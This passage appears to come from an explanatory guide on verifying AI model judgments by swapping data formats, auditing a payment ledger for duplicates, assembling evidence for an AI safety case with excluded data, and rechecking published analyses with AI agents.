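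When a model judges a table and a chart differently, the cause may be the chart's visual style rather than the chart format itself. When van Sprang and colleagues also varied the font, resolution and colour of their images of questions, even the most consistent model scored only 72.1% for consistency. A tester should therefore try more than one version of a chart before attributing a disagreement to the format.

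When a model reaches the same conclusion from two formats, the agreement is good evidence for that conclusion if the main risk is misreading one of them, and if tests on similar questions show that most of the model's errors in one format disappear in the other. The agreement is poor evidence if both formats have the same mislabelled column or missing rows, or if the model was biased toward a particular answer before it was given the data. For example, a model strongly biased toward the answer that larger diamonds cost more may give that answer even when the table and the plot both show the opposite.

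### Checking a payment ledger in an audit

A format-swap test works only if both formats contain the facts needed for the answer. For example, if an auditor asks a model whether a company paid any invoice twice, a chart of monthly spending would be useless for the test because it would show only the monthly total, not two separate payments of $4,000.

The model might search for duplicate payments by writing code that looks for matching supplier names and invoice numbers, and find none. The auditor can rerun the code and get the same result. But if the ledger lists one supplier as both "Acme Ltd" and "Acme Limited", the code will treat the names as two companies and miss a duplicate. To check the conclusion, the auditor needs the code, the list of supplier names and the ledger, with row numbers for any suspicious payments.

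A better second check would use a different method, such as searching for equal amounts paid within 30 days, regardless of the supplier's name. It would produce some false alarms, such as regular rent payments, but it would not miss a duplicate just because someone spelled the name differently.

### An evidence package for a safety case

Suppose the developers of system A want to argue in a safety case that it will make no more than five errors in any week of use. It made 11 errors in week 8, but they exclude that week because there was a power cut. The highest count in the other seven weeks is 3. The evidence supports the claim only if the exclusion is justified, and a reviewer needs four things to judge that.

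The source table should include all eight weeks so that a reviewer can find the count of 11. If each count links to the system's logs, the reviewer can also investigate the errors.

A plot of the weekly counts, with a line at five, makes the spike hard to overlook. It should also show the uncertainty in the quantity that the claim is about. A band around the mean would say little about the worst week. If none of seven weeks exceeded the limit, and weeks are independent and alike, the chance of exceeding it in any given week could still be as high as 35% at the usual 95% confidence level:

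1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

The developers would need 299 weeks without a count above five to bring that figure below 1%. Seven such weeks are therefore weak support for a claim about every future week, even if excluding week 8 is reasonable.

The code lets the reviewer confirm that the table and the plot came from the same data. It also lets the reviewer restore week 8 and see the maximum change from 3 to 11.

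The stated exclusions should include the reason for removing each week and whether the developers chose the rule before they knew the results. The power cut in week 8 might be irrelevant if the system will always have backup power, but otherwise that week may be the most important evidence in the case. Code can show that someone removed the week, but it may not include the reason. A language model reviewing the package should judge the claim with and without the excluded data and report both results.

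### Checking a published result

A reviewer who has only a paper's figure can check whether the text matches it. With the underlying table, the reviewer can also redraw the figure and ask a model to judge the same claim once from the figure and once from the table. If the two judgments differ, the model may have misread the figure, or the figure may come from an earlier version of the data.

A reviewer who has the data and code can test whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable analyses. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that rebuild published analyses and then change some of the analytical choices. Different AI analysts mostly found different problems. The changes affected 55 findings, and for 41 of these, only one analyst discovered the effect. A second checker can therefore be useful in this kind of search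 even when it does not agree with the first.

GPT-5.6 Sol rated how much each alternative analysis mattered on a scale from 1 to 9. Depending on the system, 7.5% to 19.4% of the rated results scored 7 or higher. A coauthor with medical expertise examined ten of these cases. In four of the five that came from general coding agents, the alternative analysis qualified the published conclusion only slightly. The agents saved the expert from rebuilding each analysis, but the expert still had to decide whether the alternative was scientifically reasonable and how much it changed the conclusion.
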